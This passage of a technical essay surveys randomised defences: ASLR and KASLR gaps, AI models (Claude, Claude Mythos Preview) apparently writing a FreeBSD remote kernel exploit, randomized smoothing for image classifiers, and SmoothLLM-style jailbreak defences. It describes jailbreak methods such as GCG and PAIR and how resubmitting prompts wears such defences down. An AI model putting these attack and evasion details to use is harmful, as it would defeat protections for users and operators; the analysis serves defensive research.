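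Compilers used to write fixed addresses into a program, so it worked only when loaded at one location in memory. Developers had to recompile such a program as *position-independent* code before the system could move it, and that code ran more slowly on 32-bit Intel processors. Operating-system developers could therefore randomise the locations of the stack and the libraries by themselves, but they needed help from everyone else who wrote programs to randomise the rest.

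Müller showed the result on a Debian Linux system from early 2008. The stack and libraries moved each time a program started, but the heap and the program's own code and data stayed where they were, although PaX had been able to move all of them. An attacker who couldn't find libc could look for useful code in the program itself.

*ASLR in Android Ice Cream Sandwich 4.0* (Oberheide, 2012) called ASLR "commonly an all-or-nothing proposition", because a single piece of code at a known address can supply everything an attacker needs. Before version 10.7, for example, Apple's OS X left the dynamic linker, a small program that loads libraries, at a fixed address in every process.

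| Year | System | What stayed fixed or optional |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | PaX | everything, unless the user applied the patch |
| 2003 | OpenBSD | programs not compiled as position-independent |
| 2005 | Linux 2.6.12 | the same programs, and at first the heap |
| 2006 | Windows Vista | programs not linked for ASLR |
| 2007 | OS X 10.5 | the dynamic linker, until 10.7 in 2011 |
| 2011 | Android 4.0 | programs' own code, until 4.1 in 2012 |
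| 2014 | Linux kernel (KASLR) | the whole kernel, unless switched on; on by default from 2017 |
| 2023 | FreeBSD 13.2 | 32-bit programs and the kernel |

Android had a further weakness in that its apps begin with largely the same memory layout, because the system copies them all from one parent process to start them quickly. An attacker who learns the layout of one app knows much of the layout of the others, as with the child processes of the Apache server.

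### How much randomness users get

A system can have ASLR switched on everywhere and still provide little entropy. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) measured the entropy on three desktop systems with a program that recorded the addresses of about 60 objects each time it ran. The researchers collected millions of samples per system and restarted the machines thousands of times, because Windows and macOS randomise library addresses only at startup.

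| System | Libraries move | Entropy of libraries | Entropy of the program's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.17 | at each program start | 28.8 bits | 28.9 bits |
| Linux 6.4 | at each program start | 19.0 bits if over 2 MB, otherwise 28.9 | 28.8 bits |
| Windows 11 | at each boot | 19.0 bits | 17.0 bits |
| macOS 13 on an M1 processor | at each boot | 15.6 bits | 11.6 bits |

(The paper's text gives a lower figure for macOS libraries, 12.2 bits.)

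Choosing addresses at boot helps an attacker who already has an account on the machine. The libraries are in the same place for every program, so the attacker can look up their addresses in their own program. A remote attacker can rule out each wrong guess, because the addresses stay the same until the next restart. At the paper's assumed rate of 300 guesses a second, finding a 19-bit address would take about 15 minutes on average.

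Linux 5.18 accidentally weakened address randomisation by introducing folios, a faster way of handling memory in large units. A 2-megabyte unit has to start on a 2-megabyte boundary, which fixes the lowest 21 bits of its address, compared with 12 for an ordinary page. Losing nine random bits makes a correct guess 512 times as likely. Libc, the library that attackers most want to find, lost the most protection because it is larger than 2 megabytes on the Ubuntu system the researchers tested.

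The researchers checked their estimate by attacking an old version of sudo, a program that gives Linux users administrator powers. It had a known overflow, and its memory layout changed each time it started. The attack needed 555,765 attempts on average, close to the 2^19 = 524,288 expected for 19 bits of randomness. This took 33 minutes, or 4 minutes with eight attacks running at once. *The Illusion of Randomness* recommends at least 24 bits for code that attackers commonly use and calls 30 or more good.

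The addresses of different objects are also related. On Linux, the kernel places the heap a limited random distance after the program's code, so someone who learns the heap's address has only 13 bits left to guess to find the code.

The same gaps are larger in routers, cameras and other embedded devices. *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu et al., 2022) examined more than 10,000 Linux-based firmware images and found that they used the standard defences against memory errors several times less often than desktop systems did, and that adoption was not improving. Linux had supported ASLR for years, so the missing protection can't be blamed on a lack of technology.

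### A fixed address in Android's kernel

Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, found a gap in KASLR while attacking a Pixel phone. *Defeating KASLR by doing nothing at all* (2025) describes how the researcher could already write anywhere in kernel memory but had no leak to reveal where anything was, and turned out not to need one.

The Linux kernel keeps a second view of the machine's physical memory, called the linear map. Every physical address appears in it at a fixed distance from the start:

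address in the map = physical address − P + V

On Android phones with Arm processors, the addresses where physical memory and the kernel's map of it begin are not random. Pixel phones also load the kernel at the same physical address at every start. So although KASLR moves the kernel's normal address, anyone can calculate a second address, in the map, for each piece of kernel data, and that address works on every boot. Attackers can't run code through the map, but they can read and write kernel data, which is often all they want.

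Some other phones, such as Samsung's S25, load the kernel at a random physical address. An attacker can still fill much of the memory with their own data and guess where some of it will land. On a Samsung S23, the researcher allocated about 5 gigabytes after each of 100 restarts, and the test program received some of the same physical pages every time. An attacker can therefore put forged kernel data at an address they know in advance.

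The map has a fixed start because Linux can accept additional memory while running, a feature Android uses to share memory with virtual machines. The kernel puts the map as low as possible to leave room for up to 256 gigabytes of memory that a phone will probably never have. The kernel could support both this feature and a random start, but Linux developers decided against the engineering work. When Project Zero reported the fixed map to them and the fixed loading address to the Pixel team, both replied that this was intended behaviour.

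### FreeBSD: no secret to leak

FreeBSD, a Unix system used on servers and network equipment, took longer to adopt ASLR than the others. It relied mainly on policies that restrict what each program may do, and lacked basic defences against exploits, according to *aslr*, a manual page from HardenedBSD, a more security-focused offshoot. The FreeBSD Wiki's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* lists ASLR as on by default for 64-bit programs from release 13.2. FreeBSD developers proposing the change reported that it was stable in their tests and caused no noticeable slowdown.

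The kernel remained at a fixed address, and its file-sharing server (NFS) had contained a buffer overflow for 17 years. The server copied part of each client's login message into a buffer with 96 bytes of free space. It checked only that this part was no longer than 400 bytes, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end.

A stack canary should have caught this overflow, but FreeBSD compiled its kernel with a setting that adds canaries only to functions containing character arrays, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an integer array. The attacker could therefore overwrite a return address, and because the kernel had no KASLR, they already knew which address to write.

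On 31 March, Ryan A. (2026) reported in *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)* that Claude had written a working exploit from the public description of the flaw. This took about eight hours and 44 prompts from a person, who remarked in one of them that the job should be easy because there was no KASLR. A week later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited the flaw with no human help after the first request. Its exploit could take complete control of the server from anywhere on the internet.

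The model did have to work out one value, an identifier that the server requires in each message and that depends on the machine's ID and start time. Guessing it could have taken up to 2^32 (about four billion) attempts, but a server that supports a newer version of the file-sharing protocol gives its ID and a close estimate of its start time to anyone who asks, which leaves only a few possibilities. This also explains a disagreement about who could carry out the attack. Ryan A.'s exploit needed a valid login, and according to FreeBSD's notice, taking over the kernel required an authenticated user, but Mythos Preview's route required no account or password.

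With KASLR, the attacker would also have needed a leak. This one case cannot show whether the model would have found one. The model's failure to exploit Linux remotely suggests that additional layers help, but a canary alone might also have stopped the FreeBSD attack.

OpenBSD does randomise its kernel, by linking the kernel's parts in a new order for each boot. But *Big Fish* (Griffiths, 2026) describes an attack that gave an ordinary user full control without any leak. It combined two memory errors and overwrote a kernel pointer whose location was still predictable. The attack was less serious than FreeBSD's because the attacker needed an account on the machine, but it too relied on a target at a known location.

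Later events in FreeBSD showed that a defence can fail even where it is on by default. In June, FreeBSD (2026) announced that any user could switch off ASLR for programs that run with administrator powers. The kernel was supposed to ignore such requests from ordinary users, but it discarded them only after it had chosen the program's address. The flaw affected all supported versions. FreeBSD's second-quarter status report (2026) listed 41 items, none of them a project to randomise the kernel's address, though the security team got help with a wave of AI-assisted flaw reports. That wave continued to affect the file-sharing server. OpenNET's *Уязвимости во FreeBSD, приводящие к повышению привилегий* (2026) reports that FreeBSD fixed 25 more flaws in November, including a use-after-free in that server that might let a remote client run code in the kernel.

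### What became of DieHard

DieHard's clearest descendant in a mainstream product is the Fault-Tolerant Heap, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 7 in 2009. Berger has said that DieHard directly influenced it. Windows detects programs that crash repeatedly because of heap errors and gives them an allocator that tolerates more of these errors. The allocator adds 8 bytes of padding to each block, delays reusing freed memory and ignores requests to free invalid addresses. If the program keeps crashing, Windows removes the changes.

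None of these measures requires random placement. Windows adopted DieHard's aim of keeping faulty programs running, along with fixes much like Exterminator's. It applied them only to programs already known to need them, so other programs incurred no overhead.

OpenBSD's 2008 allocator places objects at random. Novark and Berger trace it to PHKmalloc, an older BSD allocator, and do not say that it drew on DieHard. They drew on the OpenBSD allocator themselves when they made DieHarder, which combines what they considered its best features with those of DieHard.

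Windows had also put some randomness in its ordinary heap, but used it to protect the allocator's records and left the blocks themselves in predictable places. In 2004, a Windows XP update added a one-byte random value to the record in front of each block, and the allocator checked this value when the program freed the block. An attacker had a 1 in 256 chance of guessing it. Some of the record lay in front of the random value, so a short overflow could change that part without altering the value. Vista scrambled the whole record with a 32-bit random number, which was much harder to guess. Novark and Berger objected that both changes patched a design that should not have kept records next to data.

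More recent allocators make a similar compromise. Scudo has been Android's standard allocator since Android 11 in 2020. It varies the order in which it allocates small blocks and surrounds large ones with inaccessible pages but, unlike DieHard, it doesn't scatter every object across a heap twice the necessary size.

Memory use and speed are the obvious reasons why randomised allocators were not adopted more widely. A company that runs many programs on each server would notice if each program needed twice the memory, or if programs that allocate heavily ran much more slowly. Novark and Berger accepted that a practical allocator has to put several objects on each page, which limits how unpredictable the objects' addresses can be. They considered Archipelago suitable only for programs that have small heaps and seldom allocate memory.

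The effect on debugging is harder to measure. If an overflow damages an important object in one run and empty space in the next, a developer may be unable to reproduce a crash a user reported. Reusing the random seed in testing partly solves this, but only if someone recorded the seed and the program otherwise behaves identically. DieHard can also hide a bug so well that nobody fixes it. Users might welcome this, but the developers who would have to install the allocator have reason to object.

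Compatibility was a smaller obstacle, except for the replicas, which had to produce identical output. But browsers such as Firefox and Chrome use their own allocators, so an operating system cannot protect their heaps just by replacing the standard allocator.

By the 2010s, developers also had alternatives that relied less on chance, such as separating objects by type, as Apple's allocators do. This uses some extra memory but doesn't require leaving half the heap empty.

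### Bounds checks took longer

Programmers had bounds checks in the 1960s. Tony Hoare recalled in a 1980 lecture that his team's ALGOL compiler checked every array access, and that years later customers declined an option to turn the checks off. C appeared in the early 1970s without these checks, and programmers used it and its successor C++ to write the operating systems, browsers and network software that attackers now care about most.

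Memory-safe languages have spread widely. Java, JavaScript and Python have been among the most popular languages for decades, and most Android apps have always been written in memory-safe languages. The lower-level code beneath them changed slowly. Its programmers wanted direct control of memory and could not accept a garbage collector's pauses, and few safe languages met both requirements until Rust reached version 1.0 in 2015.

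Existing code was the larger obstacle to adopting Rust. An operating system can apply ASLR to a library without changes to its source code, but moving a million lines of C to Rust means rewriting them.

Android's developers began to support Rust in the operating system in 2021 and concentrated on new code, leaving most of the old code unrewritten. Google reported that memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the percentage did not fall merely because other kinds of flaw became more common.

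The decline was fast even though so much C and C++ was still in use, because new code contains more undiscovered bugs than old code. Google estimated in 2024 that new code had 3.4 to 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. If a team stops adding memory errors and keeps fixing the old ones, the total falls even if nobody rewrites the old code. These figures count only reported vulnerabilities, though, and better search tools could uncover many more in old code.

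By November 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in that code and fixed it before release. It estimated that its C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million lines. Some of the difference arises because researchers have had longer to search the C and C++ code, but this can hardly account for a factor of several thousand. The Rust flaw was a buffer overflow, and Google concluded that Scudo would have made it impossible to exploit. An inaccessible page next to the buffer, the part of Scudo that works every time, provided this protection.

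### What adoption can prove

Bounds checks protect better than ASLR but have not been adopted as widely. On 32-bit machines, attackers could defeat ASLR by guessing within minutes, but developers adopted it because it slowed programs very little and most programs needed no changes. Its spread is good evidence that it had low overhead and worked with existing software, but attacks and measurements are needed to show how well it protected anyone.

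Slow adoption is also poor evidence that a protection is weak. Adding bounds checks to existing C code took a lot of work and slowed programs down, and the benefits often went to someone else. A browser maker loses users if pages load slowly, but the users bear most of the harm from a break-in. Slowdown does not explain every delay, though. FreeBSD's developers found no noticeable slowdown from ASLR, yet they did not make it the default until more than twenty years after PaX introduced it, because they had other priorities and limited time.

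Sometimes, however, developers hold back because they doubt that a defence works. Project Zero thinks this happened with KASLR on Android. It agrees that nobody should rely on KASLR against an attacker who can already run programs on the phone, but it calls the attitude of Linux developers "fatalistic". Their low opinion of KASLR had become a reason not to fix it, and leaving it unfixed made it weaker. Yet KASLR still made remote attacks harder, and Project Zero's researchers and Google's threat analysts had not yet seen a real attack use a hardware side channel to defeat it on Android.

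Partial adoption directly reduces protection, and the average entropy may not show by how much. Suppose a program has 20 regions of code, 19 with 28 bits of entropy and one at a fixed address. The average is 26.6 bits, but if the fixed region contains the code an attacker needs, the effective entropy is zero. Apple's dynamic linker had this problem. An accurate survey finding that 95% of the code was randomised would be almost no help in judging how hard the program was to attack.

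Partial adoption has a different effect across machines. If 95% of servers use a defence, those servers still benefit from it even though the other 5% lack it. The unprotected servers mainly help attackers who would accept any server as a target.

Memory-safe code falls somewhere in between. Rewriting half of a C program in Rust removes most of the places in that half where a memory error could begin. But the two halves usually share the same memory, so an overflow in the remaining C can still overwrite the Rust code's data. Developers who can't convert everything at once gain most by starting with the code that handles untrusted input, or by moving the old C into a separate process so that its errors can't directly reach the rest of the program's memory.

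## Randomised defences for machine-learning models

A bounds check is possible because a programmer can write down the rule that an index must be less than the length of the array. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for whether a photograph shows a stop sign, so image classifiers learn from examples, which makes them vulnerable to attack. An attacker can usually make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences, and attackers have broken most of them. Several of the better defences add random noise.

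### Voting over noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed a defence with a certificate, a mathematical bound on how a model can behave for all inputs within a stated set. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the ordinary classifier on them and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so that change can alter the labels of only some copies.

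The certificate limits how many votes it can shift. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The winning label stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve, so a fraction p of the curve lies below Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

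If there are only two labels, the formula reduces to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes for "stop sign", R is 0.64. The proof looks for the classifier that would suffer most from a change of size d, given that it now produces 90% of votes for "stop sign". That turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the change, and its winning share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

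This is 61% at d = 0.5, so the label is still "stop sign". At d = 0.7 it falls to 45% and the label changes. The two labels tie at d = 0.64.

The proof holds for any classifier, including a neural network of any size. Cohen and colleagues could therefore certify a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, on which no other certified defence had worked.

| Size of change covered | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
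|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These changes are small. A change of size 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, or alter a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white is a change of size 10 or more, far larger than any in the table. An attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign can therefore make a change too large for the certificate to cover.

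### The chance that sampling goes wrong

The radius R is a deterministic guarantee about an ideal classifier that votes over all possible noise. Nobody can run that classifier, so the defender has to estimate p_A from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A. The procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of giving a radius that was too large.

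That 0.1% is a different kind of risk from the one the radius covers. The radius holds for every change of the permitted size, including changes no attacker has thought of yet. The 0.1% comes only from chance in the defender's random draw of noise, and an attacker who can't predict the noise can't raise it. The defender can also reduce it and still certify almost as many pictures, since the share certified hardly depended on it in the experiments.

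Sampling puts a firmer limit on the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, they establish only that p_A is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would extend it only to 4.3σ, and certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies already took 110 seconds.

Labelling a picture without computing a radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies. The defender abstains when the vote is close, which keeps the chance of returning a label other than the ideal classifier's to at most 0.1% per answer. Like the bound for a randomised defence against memory errors, this bound holds for every input but weakens with repeated attempts. In the worst case, an attacker who gets a thousand answers has a 63% chance of at least one wrong label, so a defender who expects many attempts should choose a rate much lower than 0.1%.

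The drawback is more abstentions. With 100 copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures, and with 10,000 copies on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions with a change slightly smaller than R, which can bring the vote close to a tie. An abstention is rather like the crash that follows a wrong guess under ASLR. It is a good result for a service that can reject the picture, but a bad one for a car that must either brake or keep going.

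### Resubmitting the same picture

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defenders should avoid randomness where they can. Their attacker prepares one altered picture and keeps submitting it until the classifier gets it wrong. They call the attacker's advantage from repetition the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

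If a randomised classifier draws new noise for each submission and labels a picture correctly with probability p, it labels that picture correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. With p = 90%, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 12%. A classifier that reuses the same noise gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the picture does not help an attacker.

Lucas and colleagues state that p^N can never exceed the accuracy of the fixed version, which is true on average over inputs but not for each one. Take 100 altered pictures, each with p = 90%. With fixed noise, the classifier gets about 90 of them right however often the attacker submits them, and about 10 wrong every time. With fresh noise, it gets about 12 right on all 20 submissions. Fixed noise is much better overall, but it is worse than fresh noise for the 10 pictures it gets wrong, since they always fail on the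 first attempt.

In their experiment, smoothing with fresh noise was less robust than smoothing with fixed noise at every setting, including the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues had used. Fresh noise does much harm only when the vote is fairly close. If 60% of a picture's noisy copies get the right label, a majority vote of 100 copies gives the wrong label about 2% of the time, so submitting the picture 100 times will probably produce at least one error. If 80% get the right label, the vote is wrong less than once in a billion attempts. The experiment used plain majority votes, and a classifier that abstains when the vote is close would avoid many of these errors.

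Lucas and colleagues then tested whether randomness helps against an attacker who uses complete knowledge of the classifier to compute the most damaging change. They compared three defences with versions that reused the same noise. Smoothing was equally robust with fresh or reused noise once predictions on about five noisy copies of the input were combined by vote. Another defence cleans up pictures with an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural a picture looks. It did nearly as well with reused noise.

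The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The attacker's change tends to disappear along with the noise. With fresh noise each time, DiffPure labelled 88% of attacked pictures correctly. Accuracy was 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. With three, it matched the fully random version.

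Lucas and colleagues fairly conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, but the drop in accuracy from 88% to 67% is still large, since errors rise from 12% to 33% of pictures. Oddly, choosing at random between just two patterns was enough to recover the difference. That choice is one bit of entropy, which in ASLR would only double an attacker's work. The gain may be partly real, because an attacker has to find a change that works under both patterns, and partly an illusion, because the attack improves its picture step by step and the pattern changes between steps. An earlier defence owed its good results to similar disruption of the attack, and attackers defeated it by averaging over the random choices. Randomness also "hinders evaluators" because a tester can no longer search the neighbourhood of a picture systematically and get the same result each time, as they can with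 fixed noise.

### Fixed noise and an attacker who varies the picture

These results differ from those for ASLR because the Nag Factor attacker submits exactly the same input each time, while an attacker guessing an address tries a different one. Changing the layout after every guess makes that search harder. An ASLR attacker who always guessed the same address would also prefer a layout that keeps changing.

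Fixed noise therefore stops only exact repetition. An attacker who fails can alter the picture in some other way and try again, or learn the fixed pattern and work on it directly. A defender could instead compute the noise from the picture and a secret key, so that the same picture always gets the same noise but the attacker can't predict it. This would also stop only exact repetition, because changing one unimportant pixel would produce a new pattern and give the attacker another chance.

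### When choosing at random beats every fixed classifier

There is also a game-theoretic argument for randomness. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat the problem as a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a change to each picture.

Suppose the classifier distinguishes cats from dogs. The attacker gains by moving cats close to the boundary over to the dog side, and leaves the rest alone. Hardly any cats then remain in the strip on the cat side of the boundary, so a defender who knows this should relabel the strip as "dog". The attacker should then change its attack in response. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, meaning that at least one side would always change its choice after seeing the other's. They also prove that for any fixed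 classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case.

Choosing at random between two classifiers can give better protection than using either one alone. In a simple example, an attacker can change any picture to fool either classifier, but no single change fools both. Accuracy under attack is 0% if the defender always uses the same classifier, but 50% if the defender tosses a coin to choose one for each picture, because the attacker has to commit to a change before the toss.

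The theorem covers two labels, counts the average error over all pictures, and assumes that the attacker incurs some penalty, however small, for altering pictures. Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by pushing every picture towards the boundary, and an equilibrium exists in which the defender can do nothing about it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extended the theory to a game in which the attacker can also randomise, and showed that approximate equilibria always exist in that game.

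The argument also counts only one submission per picture. In the coin-toss example, an attacker who submits the same altered picture five times fools the defender at least once with probability 97%. The results of Pinot and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Lucas and colleagues. A mixture lowers the average error on a single attempt, but it doesn't stop an attacker from trying again. The average matters to someone who screens each picture once, as pictures arrive from many people, while p^N matters to someone facing an attacker who needs only one success in a hundred attempts.

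In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the mixture of classifiers labelled 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training, which trains a single classifier on attacked images. The attacks took account of the defence, but later experience with randomised defences suggests some caution about any such figure.

A defender can sometimes keep the benefit of randomness and still give fixed answers. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes drawing random seeds once, in advance, and always taking a majority vote over them. With high probability, the resulting classifier is nearly as robust as the random one if the number of seeds is at least proportional to log |A|, where |A| is the number of options open to the attacker. Because of the logarithm, going from a million options to a trillion only doubles the number of seeds needed. But the vote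 can give the right answer only where the random classifier is right more than half the time, so it can't help in the coin-toss example.

Voting combines classifiers into one fixed decision, which can be worse under attack than using any of them alone. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) constructs such a case with two classifiers. The combined boundary can run close to pictures that were a safe distance from both original boundaries. If a defender instead picks one classifier at random, the error under attack is an average over the set, so it can't be worse than that of the worst member.

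### SmoothLLM

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. One well-known method, GCG, searches for a string of characters, mostly gibberish, that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Finding one string takes about 256,000 queries. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing a few of the string's characters at random usually stops it from working.

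SmoothLLM exploits this fragility by taking a vote. It makes N copies of the whole prompt, randomly replaces a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. A separate judge, which may be another model or a simple phrase search, decides which responses are jailbroken. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of them; otherwise it returns a safe one.

Let α be the probability that a single altered copy gets a safe response. The probability that the defence works is the probability that at least half of the copies are safe:

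Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose which t copies are safe. The rest of each term is the probability that exactly those copies are safe.

With ten copies and α = 80%, the formula gives a 99.36% probability that the defence holds against a single attempt. But the defence draws new random characters for each query, so an attacker can resubmit the same prompt and get a new vote, which is another case of the Nag Factor. The probability that the defence holds 100 times in a row is 0.9936^100, or about 53%. The table extends the calculation.

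| Each copy safe (α) | 10 copies, 1 query | 10 copies, 100 queries | 50 copies, 1 query | 50 copies, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 99.4% | 53% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 83% | under 0.01% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 37% | under 0.01% | 10% | under 0.01% |

More copies help a great deal when α is well above one half, and do harm when it is below one half. The probabilities can be multiplied, as with DieHard's replicas, because each copy is randomised independently. But DieHard's designers could calculate the chance of damage from the size of the heap, whereas SmoothLLM's α depends on the prompt, which the attacker writes.

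GCG succeeded against Vicuna, an open model, 98% of the time without the defence and less than 1% of the time with more than six copies. Against Llama 2, its success rate fell from 51% to below 1%. The defence did less against PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewording a request in ordinary language until the target complies, because a reworded request still makes sense with a few wrong letters in it. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

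The defence also affects ordinary users. Running N altered copies of every query takes N times as much computation, and the model has to answer garbled questions. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Changing more characters can also weaken the defence. The model then tended to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted this reply as a jailbreak.

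### What the formula for α assumes

Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the string change and succeeds otherwise. Then α is the probability that at least k of the random changes fall within the string, which can be calculated by counting.

The SmoothLLM certificate has a much weaker basis than smoothing for images. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the attack except its size, and they measure the votes on the actual image. The SmoothLLM certificate holds only for attacks that are fragile in the assumed way, so the security it offers depends mostly on that assumption.

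The assumption turned out to be false for the attacks that inspired it. In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks still worked after different numbers of changes. The success rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with i characters replaced, it was close to

0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013

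so about 1.3% of attempts would succeed however many characters the defence replaced. When the defence replaced a continuous block of characters, the floor was 4.3%. It was higher again for PAIR.

They therefore relax the assumption. A string is "(k, ε)-unstable" if it still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. The new lower limit for α is

α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[at least k changes fall within the string]

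In one of their settings, the prompt has 240 characters, the attack string takes up 100 of them, and the defence changes 24. On average, 10 of these changes fall within the string, and the chance that at least 8 do is 86%. With k = 8 and ε = 5%, α is at least 82%, so the 80% in the earlier example is realistic.

The relaxed version is more realistic, but ε comes from a curve fitted to many prompts, and an average can hide differences between attack strings. Suppose 5% of altered copies still jailbreak the model. If every attack string works on 5% of its copies, a vote of ten almost always blocks it. But the average would be the same if one string in twenty worked on all of its copies. Attackers will look for those strings, and adding more copies won't stop them. N-version programming had a similar problem with inputs that were hard for every team.

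Kumarappan and Mehrotra also acknowledge that they tested only models with 7 billion parameters, that the fitted numbers may not carry over to other models or attacks, and that the analysis assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt. In their worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed with at least 95% probability. At exactly 95% per query, the defence would hold through 20 resubmissions only 36% of the time, and through 100 less than 1% of the time.

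### Certificates from 2026

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. Their defence damages each copy of the prompt at random and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing the whole text. The model then receives normal language with most of the attacker's wording gone. The repair keeps the model far more useful than it is with SmoothLLM. Vicuna followed 38.1% of a set of detailed instructions correctly with no defence, 36.7% with this one and 19.8% with SmoothLLM.

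The guarantee in the title is conditional. The defence works with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

For ten copies and a 99% success rate, the bound requires α to be at least 98%. The exact binomial formula gives a 99.4% success rate at α = 80%, so the bound is safe but far from tight for small N. It also doesn't show how to find α for a prompt that an attacker hasn't written yet. Lin and colleagues try to derive α from the amount of random damage, using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a quantity can change. This part of the argument fails because they treat the constant as a minimum rate of improvement, when it is a maximum.

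In tests, the defence worked well against some attacks and poorly against others. GCG succeeded at most 1% of the time. AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer method that combines several jailbreak strategies, succeeded 38% of the time on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5, compared with 80% and 60% respectively without a defence. PAIR succeeded 22% of the time on Vicuna when it could adapt to the defence. The attacks that succeeded beat a majority vote of ten copies, so many of their prompts probably had an α below one half. For those prompts, using more copies would have weakened the defence.

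Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a certificate that needs no assumption about how fragile attacks are. Their defence hides a random selection of the user's words (strictly, tokens, the pieces of text a model works with) and votes over many such selections. If an attacker has changed r tokens out of n and the defence keeps k of them, the probability that it keeps none of the changed ones is

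ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

With probability ρ, the model receives the same input as it would have without the attack. This reasoning is sound and similar to that for images. In the worst case, the attacker controls all the other selections, so the winning answer can lose a share 1 − ρ of the votes to the runner-up. The winner is safe only if its lead is greater than 2(1 − ρ).

The proof in the paper reaches this condition, but the theorem states a weaker one, a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ, and the reported results use the weaker version. At the recommended setting, the defence keeps 70% of the tokens. Even if the attacker changes only one token, ρ is just 30%, and the condition from the proof requires a lead of 140% of the votes. No lead can exceed 100%, so the method certifies nothing at this setting.

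The reported average certified radius of about 14 changed tokens doesn't follow from the weaker condition either. With 100,000 samples, the largest lead anyone can establish is about 99.986%, and at that lead the weaker condition certifies at most 7 changed tokens. The correct condition can certify a few changes if the defence hides far more of the prompt. Keeping 10% of the tokens allows up to 6 changes, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test then falls to 34%, from 68% when the defence keeps 90%.

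The measured attack rates don't depend on the theorem. Cheng and colleagues report that the defence reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. That would make it a promising statistical safeguard with a measured failure rate, but not a certificate. However, the paper's text and tables are inconsistent in places. For instance, SmoothLLM's certified accuracy is 62.1% in a table and 4.2% in the discussion of that table, so the other figures need checking too.

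Even a correct certificate for changes to a handful of tokens would cover few of the changes attackers make. GCG typically adds a whole string, and PAIR rewrites the entire request. Most of these tests also used small models or ones that were several years old by 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### A theorem against random rewriting

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, approach the matter from the other side and prove that a certain kind of defence can't be complete. They consider a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. Every prompt x has a score f(x) for how far the model's behaviour departs from what its developers want, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They prove, with a computer-checked proof, that no wrapper can have all of these properties at once:

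- it is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites
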